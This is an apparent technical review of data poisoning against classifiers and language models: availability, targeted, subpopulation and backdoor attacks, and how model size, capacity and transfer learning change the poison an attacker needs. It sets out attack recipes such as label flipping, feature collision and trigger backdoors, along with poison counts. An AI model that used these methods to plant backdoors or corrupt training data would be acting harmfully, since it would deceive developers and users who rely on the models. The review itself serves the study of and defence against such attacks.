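# How model size and transfer learning affect data poisoning attacks on image, text and tabular classifiers

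## Poisoning attacks, model size and transfer learning: the terms and measures

A data poisoning attack makes a machine-learning model fail by corrupting the data it learns from. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, a written comment or a row of a table, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples. An attacker who can insert altered examples can change how the trained model behaves without directly modifying the model or its training code. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

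Models have since grown by several orders of magnitude, and many developers now adapt a pretrained network to their task instead of training one from scratch. Researchers have studied whether either change helps the attacker, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they measure attacks in different units.

### What the attacker controls

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and can insert new examples or modify existing ones. If the attacker inserts examples, the developer intends to train on a clean set D but actually trains on D plus a poisoned set P, and the training procedure lowers the model's error on P just as it does on D.

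That much access is realistic for data from the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domain names that the collection still pointed to. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, mentions a cruder attack in which extremists uploaded wrongly labelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

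Attackers differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A weaker attacker knows only the design, or none of these, and creates the poison using a stand-in model trained on similar data.

### Four goals

An availability attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify particular inputs that the attacker chose in advance, without affecting the others. A subpopulation attack targets a whole subgroup of natural inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, while the model works normally on inputs outside the subgroup. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

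The same goals look like this on the three kinds of data:

| Goal | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | A street-sign classifier confuses stop signs with speed limits in general | A spam filter blocks so much ordinary mail that people switch it off | An income classifier errs on people of every kind |
| Targeted | One particular photograph of an aeroplane comes out as "frog" | One particular hostile film review comes out as favourable | One particular person's record comes out as "high income" |
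| Subpopulation | A gender classifier fails on faces from one age and ethnic group | A toxicity filter flags harmless comments that mention Buddhism | An income classifier fails on people of one race, sex and level of education |
| Backdoor | Any picture with a small patch in the corner comes out as the attacker's class | Any review that contains a certain rare word comes out as favourable | Any malware file with a certain combination of feature values passes as harmless |

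The subpopulation attack is the newest of the four. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced it using a filter function F, which gives 1 for inputs the attacker wants to harm and 0 for all others. The attack is a targeted attack if F selects a single input, an availability attack if it selects every possible input, and a subpopulation attack if its selection falls usefully in between. Backdoor attacks do not fit on this scale because the attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input that carries the trigger.

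Other sources classify attacks differently. NIST classifies subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as targeted, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts availability attacks with "integrity" attacks, using backdoors as its main example of the latter. A result about "targeted poisoning" may therefore concern one photograph, one demographic group or one trigger, and there is no reason to expect model size to matter equally for all three.

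### Two ways of making poison

Label flipping gives an input a wrong label without changing the input. For example, the attacker labels a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit", marks an abusive comment as harmless, or switches the income bracket in a row of census data. The method needs almost no computation and works on any kind of data, but the attacker must control the labels, and a person who checks the examples can spot the errors.

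In a clean-label attack, the altered inputs carry labels that look correct. This suits cases where someone other than the attacker labels the data. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where the attacker can shape the features of a program file and submit it to a threat-intelligence platform, which is open to anyone, and antivirus software then assigns the label. The early attack on spam filters was similar. The attackers wrote real spam, which a filter's owner would rightly label as spam, and padded it with words from ordinary correspondence, so that the filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked legitimate mail.

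For images the alteration can be too small to notice. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark study of such attacks, set out one well-known recipe, feature collision. The attacker starts from a target image t, say an aeroplane, and a base image b, say a frog, and searches for a new image x that makes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

as small as possible. Here f is the part of a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps x looking like the frog; the first pulls its features towards those of the aeroplane. A human labels x "frog". A classifier trained on x then learns that this neighbourhood of feature space belongs to frogs, and the untouched aeroplane photograph falls into it. The recipe presupposes that the attacker has f or a good imitation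 of it, which is a smaller obstacle when the victim builds on a public network that anyone can download. "Clean" is also a matter of degree: Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some published attacks distorted their images visibly, in one case turning a cat into something unrecognisable.

### Training regimes, and where poison gets in

A neural-network classifier consists of a feature extractor, usually many layers deep, and a final layer that converts features into a class. Training from scratch starts every parameter at a random value and trains them all on the task's own data. Transfer learning starts from a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a large general dataset. In last-layer training, the developer freezes the pretrained extractor and trains only a new final layer. In full fine-tuning, all the pretrained parameters can change.

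The task data can alter far fewer parameters in last-layer training than in full fine-tuning. Jagielski and colleagues took VGG-16, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and adapted it to classify faces by gender. Last-layer training adjusted about 8,000 parameters, and full fine-tuning adjusted about 134 million.

Authors also use these names inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for last-layer training, in which only the classification layer changes. The "transfer learning" benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise freezes the extractor. Jagielski and colleagues retrain the final transformer block as well as the last layer in what they label the last-layer version of BERT, a pretrained text network, so that model lies between the two regimes.

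Training from scratch exposes a developer to poison in one dataset, while transfer learning exposes them to poison in two, the pretraining data and the task data. Poison in the task data acts while the developer adapts the network. It can change only the final layer under last-layer training, but it can change every layer under full fine-tuning. Poison in the pretraining data acts earlier, usually at another organisation, and reaches the developer inside the downloaded network. Last-layer training keeps the feature extractor frozen, so it leaves such a flaw unchanged. Full fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite it, though *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists language triggers that persist through fine-tuning. A supplier could also tamper with the parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning and which may look much the same to the developer who downloads the network. Last-layer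 training therefore limits what task poison can change but leaves inherited poison in place, so whether transfer learning is safer depends on where the poison entered.

### Size, capacity and the amount of data

In writing about poisoning, "at scale" may refer to the number of parameters, the model's capacity or the volume of training data. These often increase together, but they don't have to.

Model size is the number of parameters. Capacity is how complicated a pattern a training procedure can fit, and it depends on size, on regularisation (penalties that discourage the model from fitting every detail) and on which parameters the developer trains. In the VGG-16 example, the network has the same size in both regimes, but Jagielski and colleagues call the frozen version "small" and the fully trained one "large" because their capacities differ. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues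 (2024) varied size itself, using image networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers and BERT models of different sizes, and they used "capacity", "complexity" and parameter count more or less interchangeably. The distinction matters little within one family of models trained in one way, but it would be a mistake to apply their conclusions to a huge frozen network with a tiny trainable layer on top.

Data volume is the factor most likely to be confused with model size, because developers generally train larger language models on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They put 250 poisoned documents into the training data at each size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016%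 for the largest, a more than twentyfold decrease. Their finding that a near-constant number of documents suffices therefore concerns size and data volume together. To separate the two, they also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. In experiments on classifiers, researchers more often keep the dataset fixed and change the model, which isolates the effect of size but reveals little about what happens when a developer adopts a bigger model and collects more data for it.

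### Counting the poison

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poisoning rate is that number as a share of the whole set. The subgroup ratio, α, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones within the targeted subgroup. Some papers also call α the "poisoning rate". Jagielski and colleagues do this, so a "rate" of 2 in their results means two poisoned examples for each clean one in the subgroup.

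If an attacker flips the labels of 200 examples in a training set of 50,000, the poisoning rate is 200/50,000, or 0.4%. If all 200 are in a subgroup of 300, two thirds of that subgroup is poisoned, and α, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in it, is 200/100, or 2. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of label flipping. They calculate the number of flips in a subgroup of n examples as αn/(1 + α), which here gives 2 × 300/3 = 200.

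Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who can only add examples. All 300 clean examples remain, so the attacker must add αn poisoned ones, here 600, to reach the same ratio. In general, an attacker who adds examples needs 1 + α times as many poisoned examples as one who flips labels.

| What the attacker does | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Clean examples left in subgroup | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
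| Flips 200 labels | 200 | 0.4% | 100 | 2 |
| Adds 600 examples | 600 | 1.2% | 300 | 2 |
| Adds 200 examples | 200 | 0.4% | 300 | 0.67 |

The last row has the same poison count as the first and almost the same poisoning rate. In the first row, the 200 poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones in their subgroup two to one, but in the last row they are in the minority. Against a model that gives each subgroup its majority label, the attack would therefore succeed in the first row and fail in the last, and neither the count nor the rate reflects this.

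### Measuring the harm

The usual measure for targeted and backdoor attacks is attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs, or of attack trials, on which the model does what the attacker wants. Schwarzschild and colleagues counted trials. In each trial, they chose a target image at random, trained a model on the poisoned data and checked whether it misclassified that image. They ran 100 trials for most results, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of five percentage points. In their experiments on a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, Souly and colleagues measured the share of texts written after the trigger in which the switch occurred. They also reported how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, because a model that always answers in German would score perfectly on the first measure.

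Measuring a subpopulation attack requires comparing a clean model with a poisoned one. Target damage is the clean model's accuracy on the targeted subgroup minus the poisoned model's. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, target damage is 0.40. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on inputs outside the subgroup, and a stealthy attacker wants it close to zero. Such an attack barely changes overall accuracy. If the subgroup makes up 0.6% of the test data, a target damage of 0.50 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

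Target damage is the drop in accuracy from the clean model to the poisoned one, so it depends on how accurate the clean model was. Suppose a larger model scores 96% on a subgroup and a smaller one 85%, and poisoning reduces both to 60%. The larger model has more target damage (0.36 against 0.25), but the two are now equally accurate on the subgroup. A sound comparison of model sizes therefore includes the accuracy after poisoning as well as the drop.

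### Why results do not line up

No formula converts one of these measures into another. A 90% success rate on single photographs and a target damage of 0.40 on a demographic group describe different events, and the lower figure may represent far more wrong predictions. Even two figures for target damage may not be comparable. Jagielski and colleagues reported averages over the one, five or ten worst-hit subgroups, many of which they found by clustering the data. Gupta and colleagues averaged over all the subgroups they attacked, which they defined by human annotations. Jagielski and colleagues' method will tend to give higher figures whatever the model.

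Fixing the poisoning rate does not make experiments comparable either. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, which also changed the number of poisoned examples. They saw no consistent trend across attacks, and for two of the attacks, which one looked stronger depended on the size of the dataset. In their benchmark on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a 1% rate meant 25 poisoned images among 2,500 for transfer learning but 500 among 50,000, twenty times as many, for training from scratch.

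Training details unrelated to model size or poison can obscure the effects of both. The feature-collision attack succeeded in 92% of trials in a close copy of its original test, but in only 51% when the training images were randomly flipped and cropped, a routine step in image training. If one study trains a small model without that step and another trains a large model with it, comparing their results reveals almost nothing about the effect of size.

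"Few examples" is ambiguous in the same ways. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues are few in number and a tiny share of the data. The 0.01% of LAION-400M that an attacker could have bought is also a tiny share, but it comes to roughly 40,000 images. The 200 flipped labels in the worked example are few by both measures, yet they make up two-thirds of the group they are meant to harm. To check a claim that a few poisoned examples can compromise large models, a reader needs the number of poisoned examples, the size of the training set and, if the attack targets a subgroup, the number of clean examples left in it.

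## Theory: why greater capacity could help or hinder an attacker

Theorists have found reasons why greater capacity could either help or hinder an attacker. A model that can fit more complicated patterns can treat a small subgroup separately from the rest of the data, so a little poison there may be enough to change how the model labels that subgroup. The model may also have room for a hidden rule that leaves its ordinary behaviour intact. But a model that learns its task from fewer clean examples gives a defender more data to spare, so a good defence could withstand more poison. The proofs behind these arguments concern idealised learners, and most do not include the number of parameters.

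### Rare subgroups and memorisation

The argument that capacity helps the attacker begins with the long tail of real data. In a 2020 paper that Gupta and colleagues build on, Vitaly Feldman modelled a dataset as a mixture of k subgroups, where subgroup i makes up a share γᵢ of the data. A few subgroups are common, but many are so rare that a training set may contain only one example of each, such as an object photographed from an unusual angle.

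A learner that treats a lone example as noise will probably misclassify the rest of that example's subgroup. Getting one rare subgroup wrong barely raises the overall error, but a dataset can contain many of them. If 1,000 subgroups each make up 0.01% of the data, a learner that ignores them all is guessing on a tenth of its inputs. Feldman proved that a learner has to memorise such examples to bring its error as low as possible. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found closely matched pairs of training and test examples in real datasets where the model's success on the test example depended on having memorised the training example.

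Memorising a subgroup's few labels helps the model because it has no other evidence about that subgroup, so an attacker who sets those labels controls the predictions for it.

### Local dependence and the majority label

Gupta and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Training involves chance, so the same learner can return a different classifier f each time it runs on the same data. For any input x, there is therefore a probability that the trained classifier outputs class 1. The learner is δ-local if, for every dataset and every input x in it,

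TV( f(x), f(x′) ) ≤ δ,

where x′ is a random member of x's own subgroup and TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With two classes, it is simply the gap between two probabilities. Suppose a learner labels one comment "toxic" in 90% of training runs, and labels a random comment from the same subgroup "toxic" in 85%. The gap for that comment is 0.05. At δ = 0, every member of a subgroup gets the same treatment.

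Their Theorem 1 concerns a learner with δ = 0 that makes as few errors as possible on its N training examples. For any subgroup i, an attacker who flips 2γᵢN labels makes the learner misclassify that subgroup with probability at least 1 − exp(−9γᵢN/5).

A learner that must give a whole subgroup one label makes the fewest errors by choosing the label that most of the subgroup's training examples carry. An attacker who flips more than half of those labels therefore makes it choose the wrong one. The proof then has to show that 2γᵢN is more than half. The subgroup has γᵢN training examples on average, but the number varies from sample to sample. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that it exceeds 4γᵢN to exp(−9γᵢN/5). Otherwise, 2γᵢN flips are enough.

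| Expected size of subgroup, γN | Flips in the theorem, 2γN | Guaranteed probability of success | Flips that tip the majority if the subgroup has exactly its expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 97.3% | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.99% | 3 |
| 300 | 600 | almost 100% | 151 |

The bound is loose because it allows for a subgroup four times its expected size, which almost never happens unless the expected size is tiny. A subgroup with an expected size of 300 will not normally have 600 labels to flip. With a smaller safety margin, the same inequality gives at most 360 members with probability above 99.5%, so 181 flips are enough. An attacker who can count the members needs to flip just over half of their labels, and fewer if some are already wrong. For example, if 30 of 300 labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 121 of the correct ones leaves 149 correct and 151 wrong.

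For a fully local learner, the attack starts to succeed when the subgroup ratio α reaches 1. The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the subgroup, so if the developer collects ten times as much data of the same kind, the attacker needs ten times as many flipped labels.

In real classifiers, damage grows more gradually. When Jagielski and colleagues added mislabelled faces to the training data of a fully fine-tuned network, average target damage over ten subgroups was 0.13 at α = 0.5, 0.24 at α = 1 and 0.32 at α = 2. A fully local learner would have shown almost no damage at α = 0.5 and nearly total damage at α = 2. The network's predictions for a subgroup evidently depended only partly on that subgroup's own labels.

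### Why a local learner cannot defend itself

Jagielski and colleagues had earlier proved a related result for an attacker who adds examples. They place a stricter condition on the learner, which must label each subgroup using only the training labels inside it. The attacker copies the examples in the smallest subgroup and gives each copy the opposite label, so that the subgroup contains equal numbers of each label. The learner would have received the same data if the added labels had been genuine and the original ones poison, so no procedure that uses only these labels can reliably recover the correct label.

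The smallest of k subgroups has at most N/k members, so N/k added examples suffice. If the subgroups are unequal, the attacker may need far fewer. Jagielski and colleagues show that fewer than 2γN examples suffice with a probability they put at 1 − exp(−γN/2) or more, where γ is the smallest subgroup's expected share of the data. In their example, with 1,000 training examples, five subgroups and a smallest share of 1%, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability of 99.3%, whereas the N/k formula gives 200.

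They also show that a defence can make matters worse in such a case. They built a small artificial dataset of three subgroups with 20 examples each, and added 30 poisoned examples to one of them. The defence TRIM, which repeatedly deletes the examples that the current model fits worst, deleted the genuine examples instead of the poisoned ones. The model was logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that the theorem does not cover, but the difficulty is the same, because genuine examples look anomalous once poisoned examples outnumber them in a subgroup.

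The result applies only to automatic defences. A person who checks a carefully labelled validation set, with enough examples of each subgroup, has information that the poisoned training set lacks. This check requires the developer to know which subgroups an attacker might choose. The theorem also does not apply to a learner that avoids subgroup-wide decisions, and Jagielski and colleagues report that no subgroup in their experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even at α = 2.

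Taking the majority label works very well against accidental errors. Jagielski and colleagues adapted their model partly from work by Li and colleagues, who used a similar one to explain why certain wide neural networks resist random label noise. If 10,000 examples are split into 100 equal subgroups and 500 wrong labels are spread evenly among them, each subgroup has five wrong labels out of 100, and a local learner still labels every subgroup correctly. But an attacker who puts 51 wrong labels in one subgroup changes the label the learner gives it. A model's tolerance of random label noise is therefore weak evidence that it can resist a subpopulation attack.

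### Where model size comes in

Neither theorem contains a parameter count, and locality is not the same as model size. For example, Jagielski and colleagues list k-nearest neighbours among the locally dependent learners, but it has no trained parameters. It labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples.

The definition of a δ-local learner does not capture capacity either. A classifier that labels every comment "harmless" treats all members of a subgroup alike, so it satisfies the definition with δ = 0, but an attacker cannot change its answer for one small subgroup by poisoning that subgroup. Theorem 1 excludes this case by also assuming that the learner makes as few training errors as possible. The proof takes this to mean that the learner can choose each subgroup's label independently. That freedom is a form of capacity, and a learner needs enough of it to separate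 the subgroup from its neighbours. The theorem gives no reason to think that capacity beyond that point increases the danger.

Gupta and colleagues link locality to model size by citing earlier experimental evidence that large networks rely on memorising individual examples, and that memorisation becomes stronger as models grow, especially for unusual examples. They infer that larger models depend more on local subgroups and are therefore easier to poison. In their example with artificial clusters of points, poisoning one cluster visibly bent the boundary of a two-layer network with 300 nodes. It barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place. The inference is plausible, but it is supported by experiments and not by the theorem.

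A subpopulation attack works only if the model extends the poisoned labels to members of the subgroup that it has never seen. A model with very great capacity could instead fit each poisoned example as an isolated exception and label similar examples correctly. It would then have memorised all the poison without suffering any target damage, so vulnerability need not rise steadily with capacity. A rigid model pools the subgroup with the surrounding data, a more flexible one fits the subgroup's own labels, and a still more flexible one might treat the poisoned examples as exceptions. Only an experiment can show where a given network lies on this range.

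### Regularisation and the attacker's stand-in model

A separate line of work looks at capacity directly, by changing how strongly training penalises complicated solutions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied availability attacks in which the attacker optimises each poisoned example to raise the model's error on clean data. For a small change to a poisoned example, the resulting increase in that error is approximately

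(size of the change) × (size of the victim's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient).

The gradient here measures how much the victim's error on clean data changes when the attacker alters the poisoned example and the model retrains. Weakly regularised models tend to have larger gradients, so the same alteration raises their error more.

They tested this on pictures of handwritten eights and nines, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones added (20% of the enlarged set). They used four types of classifier, namely support vector machines (SVMs, which look for the widest gap between two classes) with straight boundaries, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each, and the attacker had full knowledge of the victim. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the weakly regularised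 version made significantly more errors for all four types. On a second task, recognising one person's face, the difference was significant for every type except logistic regression.

Demontis and colleagues stress that these comparisons hold only within one learning algorithm. The size of a gradient in an SVM cannot be compared with its size in a neural network. Their nonlinear classifiers were generally more robust than their linear ones, even though nonlinear classifiers can fit more complicated patterns. Ranking all their models by flexibility, regardless of type, could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about capacity.

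The cosine in the formula matters when an attacker does not know the victim's parameters and optimises the poison on a surrogate model instead. If the two models' gradients point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the poison has its full effect. If the cosine is 0.2, it has only about a fifth of that effect. Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogates for poisoning were generally those whose complexity matched the victim's, because their gradients were better aligned. However, strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates transferred better to linear victims. On the face data, with only 300 training images, the surrogate's complexity made no significant difference.

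If a researcher optimises poison on a small surrogate network and then tests it on networks of increasing size, the larger ones may look safer merely because they resemble the surrogate less. Plain label flipping avoids this problem because it uses no surrogate.

The same paper contains evidence that capacity can protect a model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, resisted the poison well, and so did neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit outlying poisoned images without changing how they classify the others, as in the isolated exception described above. But this explanation is untested. They had no method for optimising poison directly against a random forest, and they described the design of efficient availability attacks on neural networks as an open problem. These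 models faced only poison made for other models, so their robustness may partly reflect a weaker attack.

### Spare capacity and backdoors

A subpopulation attack has to overcome clean examples that contradict it, but a backdoor usually does not, because clean data rarely contain the trigger. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a set of possible classifiers includes one that implements both the correct rule and a backdoor.

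Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose input has d features, while clean data vary in only s < d directions. Imagine a spam filter that computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and calls a message spam if the result is positive. The features x₁ and x₂ count ordinary words, and x₃ indicates a rare symbol that no clean message contains. Since x₃ is always 0 in clean data, the weight w₃ can take any value without affecting accuracy. The attacker now adds spam messages that contain the symbol and labels them "not spam". To fit them, training makes w₃ strongly negative. The filter works as before on ordinary mail, and the symbol lets spam through.

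Manoj and Blum prove that such an attack succeeds with a poison count on the order of

(VC + log(1/p)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs that may escape the backdoor, p is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. The result assumes a learner that fits its training data without error. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula. As the developer adds clean data, the poisoning rate falls towards zero and the same number of poisoned examples continues to work.

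The formula gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attacker, and this number rises with capacity. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, it is about 130 for a VC dimension of 10 and about 10,000 for a VC dimension of 1,000, each multiplied by an unknown constant. This does not show that bigger models require more poison, because a smaller number may also be enough. The theorem also does not show that each increase in capacity reduces the number of poisoned examples needed.

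Greater size does help the attacker in another way. A linear classifier on d features has d weights, so d is a parameter count. Manoj and Blum show that a randomly chosen trigger works if d is at least on the order of s·log(s/p)/m², where m is the margin, the distance that separates clean examples from the decision boundary. A random direction in such a large space lies almost entirely outside the few directions that clean data occupy, so the attacker can succeed without knowing what the clean data look like.

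To go beyond linear models, Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real task, such that however the k sets are labelled, some available classifier produces those labels and still agrees with the correct rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1. If the sets consist of inputs carrying possible triggers, a capacity of zero means that no backdoor attack can succeed under their conditions, and any higher value means that a successful attack exists. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results.

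Memorisation capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, because picking one input from each of the k sets gives k points that the classifiers can label in every way. But a high VC dimension does not guarantee that a model can fit a backdoor, because that depends on how much capacity the training data leave unused. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights has no spare directions if its training data vary in all 1,000, whereas one with 100 weights has 50 spare directions if its data vary in only 50. A developer who adopts a larger model and also collects more varied data could therefore end up with either more spare capacity or less.

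Restricting the learner's capacity can expose the attack. Manoj and Blum consider triggers that move an input by no more than the margin m, and a learner that keeps the overall size of its weights below 1/m. Once there is enough poison, no classifier within that limit fits the whole training set with the required margin, though one would have fitted the clean data. The developer can see from this failure that something is wrong. An unrestricted learner would have fitted everything, so the developer would have had no such warning.

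### How quickly a model learns a backdoor

Memorisation capacity settles whether a backdoor can exist, but not whether training will find it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily a model takes one up. They trained classifiers to minimise

(loss on clean data) + β × (loss on poisoned data) + λ × (size of the weights),

where loss is a measure of error, and raised β gradually from 0, which ignores the poison, to 1, which gives it full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test inputs that carry the trigger against β. If it drops steeply near β = 0, even slight exposure to the poison is enough to implant the backdoor. Their measure of vulnerability is the slope at that point, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the model is not learning the trigger.

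Regularisation flattens the curve because it makes the weights harder to move. In a model with one weight, a squared penalty adds 2λ to the curvature of the training objective, and the weight shifts by an amount proportional to 1/(h + 2λ), where h is the curvature due to the data. With h = 0.2, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 makes the shift about 50 times smaller, other things being equal. Cinà and colleagues show the effect with an SVM on two-dimensional data. The classifier fitted the poisoned points at a low β when λ was 1, but only as β approached 1 when λ was 10.

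They then varied λ and other settings on handwritten digits and photographs. Most of their photograph classifiers were built on a frozen pretrained network, so capacity changed while model size stayed the same. The classifiers learned the backdoor faster when regularisation was weaker, the poisoning rate was higher, or the trigger was larger or more visible. They also found a range of settings in which the classifier was accurate on clean data and the backdoor failed. Their explanation is that a backdoor requires a considerably more complicated decision boundary than the task itself, and a sufficiently regularised model cannot produce one.

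If that range exists for large networks too, a developer could reduce the capacity that training uses without shrinking the network. Cinà and colleagues count both the number of neurons and the number of passes through the training data among the settings that control complexity. A large network trained briefly may therefore have less effective capacity than a smaller one trained for a long time, and a comparison of sizes that lets training time vary could confuse the effect of size with that of training time.

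### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) asked how much poison even the best defence could withstand. Suppose that the most data-efficient learner for a task needs n clean examples to classify a given input x₀ correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that, in a training set of N examples, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned examples before an attacker can reduce accuracy on x₀ to the level of guessing.

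Intuitively, if a learner needs at least n examples to learn a task and one example in every n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain about one poisoned example. The learner therefore cannot count on getting enough clean data to learn the task.

The attacker in the conjecture knows the true distribution of the data and can remove examples as well as insert them. The conjecture applies to one input at a time, since some inputs are harder to classify than others. A handwritten 1 is easy to recognise from a few examples, while 6, 8 and 9 look more alike, so the tolerable amount of poison should differ between these digits.

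Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in a few simplified problems. The easiest, which they call bijection uncovering, represents a task with perfect features. The inputs fall into k clusters, each cluster corresponds to exactly one of k classes, and the learner can already tell which inputs belong together. It only has to learn which label goes with which cluster. The proof also requires that the learner treat labels as arbitrary names, so that swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data swaps them in its predictions too.

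With clean data, the learner needs to see an example from x₀'s cluster, or else identify its label by elimination. Wang and colleagues show that reaching accuracy τ requires at least

log(2 − 2τ) / log(1 − 2/k)

examples. For 90% accuracy, this gives at least 8 examples when there are 10 classes and at least 80 when there are 100.

The attacker picks a wrong label to which the learner assigned a probability of at most 1/k on x₀, and swaps it with the label of x₀'s class throughout the training set. The learner then receives exactly the data it would have received if the two classes had been the other way round, so it now assigns the true label a probability of at most 1/k, which reduces accuracy on x₀ to chance. The swap affects two clusters out of k, or 2N/k examples on average. In a training set of 10,000, that is 2,000 examples with 10 classes and 200 with 100 classes, even though the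 100-class task needs ten times as much clean data.

This agrees with the theory of local learners. If all k subgroups are equally common, γ is 1/k, so the 2γN flips in Theorem 1 also come to 2N/k. Local dependence and data efficiency are different ideas, but in this simple setting they lead to the same number, which depends on how many subgroups the task divides the data into.

The other two proved cases support the same inverse relationship. In instance memorisation, where m possible inputs have unrelated labels, a learner needs on the order of m examples, and the attacker only has to delete the roughly N/m copies of x₀. In the other case, each class is a round Gaussian cloud. An input almost equally far from the two nearest class centres takes more clean data to classify correctly than one that clearly belongs to its class, and less poison to change its label. For general problems, the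 relationship was still a conjecture in the 2022 paper.

Under the conjecture, better features favour the defender. Suppose a developer has N = 50,000 training examples and the best available learner needs n = 100 of them, so N/n is 500. If pretrained features reduce n to 10, N/n rises to 5,000. The number of poisoned examples that the model can withstand is N/n multiplied by an unknown constant. If the constant stays the same, this limit increases tenfold, for example from 50 to 500 with a constant of 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the pretrained features are clean, because the attacker in the conjecture can alter only the task data.

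The conjecture does not imply that larger models are more data-efficient, so applying this argument to model size requires another empirical premise. A large pretrained network may need fewer task examples than a small one, but a large network trained from scratch on little data may need more.

### How both arguments can be right

The Lethal Dose Conjecture concerns the limit on what the best possible defence can achieve, whereas the arguments from memorisation and spare capacity are mostly about ordinary training, in which the learner fits whatever data it receives. A higher limit does not help a developer who does nothing to reach it. Wang and colleagues argue that partition ensembles, which train many models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote, come within a constant factor of the limit if the conjecture holds and the underlying learner is efficient enough. There is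 no such assurance for a single model trained on all the data.

Features that help a model learn from fewer examples may make it easier to poison under ordinary training, even though they increase the number of poisoned examples that an ideal defence could tolerate. Suppose that the features that reduced n from 100 to 10 also cut from 100 to 10 the number of poisoned examples needed to teach the model a false rule. An attacker would then need a tenth as many poisoned examples against ordinary training, while the most that an ideal defence could tolerate would rise tenfold.

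How much this efficiency matters depends on whether the clean data contradict the poison. In a subpopulation attack they do, and a model that learns quickly from the poisoned members of a subgroup also learns quickly from the clean ones. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples therefore still matters, and the gain in efficiency may largely cancel out. In a backdoor attack with an unusual trigger, the poisoned examples are the only evidence of what the trigger should mean, so a model that needs fewer of them is easier to attack.

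The difference also affects how the risk changes as the dataset grows. Against a local learner, an attacker targeting a subgroup needs more poisoned examples as the number of clean examples in that subgroup increases. Against a learner with spare capacity, a fixed number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor however much clean data the developer adds. An attacker could therefore find it hard to target a well-represented subgroup in a large model trained on a large dataset, but still be able to plant a backdoor with a few hundred poisoned examples.

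## Image, text and tabular classifiers of different sizes under the same attack

Researchers can test directly whether size matters with a size sweep, repeating one attack on models of different sizes and comparing the harm. Gupta and colleagues illustrated the idea on artificial data, then ran 1,626 label-flipping attacks in such sweeps on tables, written comments and photographs.

For the artificial data, which were points on a plane, the researchers scattered 25 cluster centres around the centres of two classes, drew a random number of points around each cluster centre, and flipped a fraction of the labels at random to imitate ordinary mistakes. They then poisoned one cluster at α = 2 and trained six models, from logistic regression to a network with four layers and 375 nodes. They drew each model's decision boundary before and after poisoning by classifying a grid of points. The straight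 boundary of the logistic regression hardly moved, while the boundaries of the more complex networks bent around the poisoned cluster.

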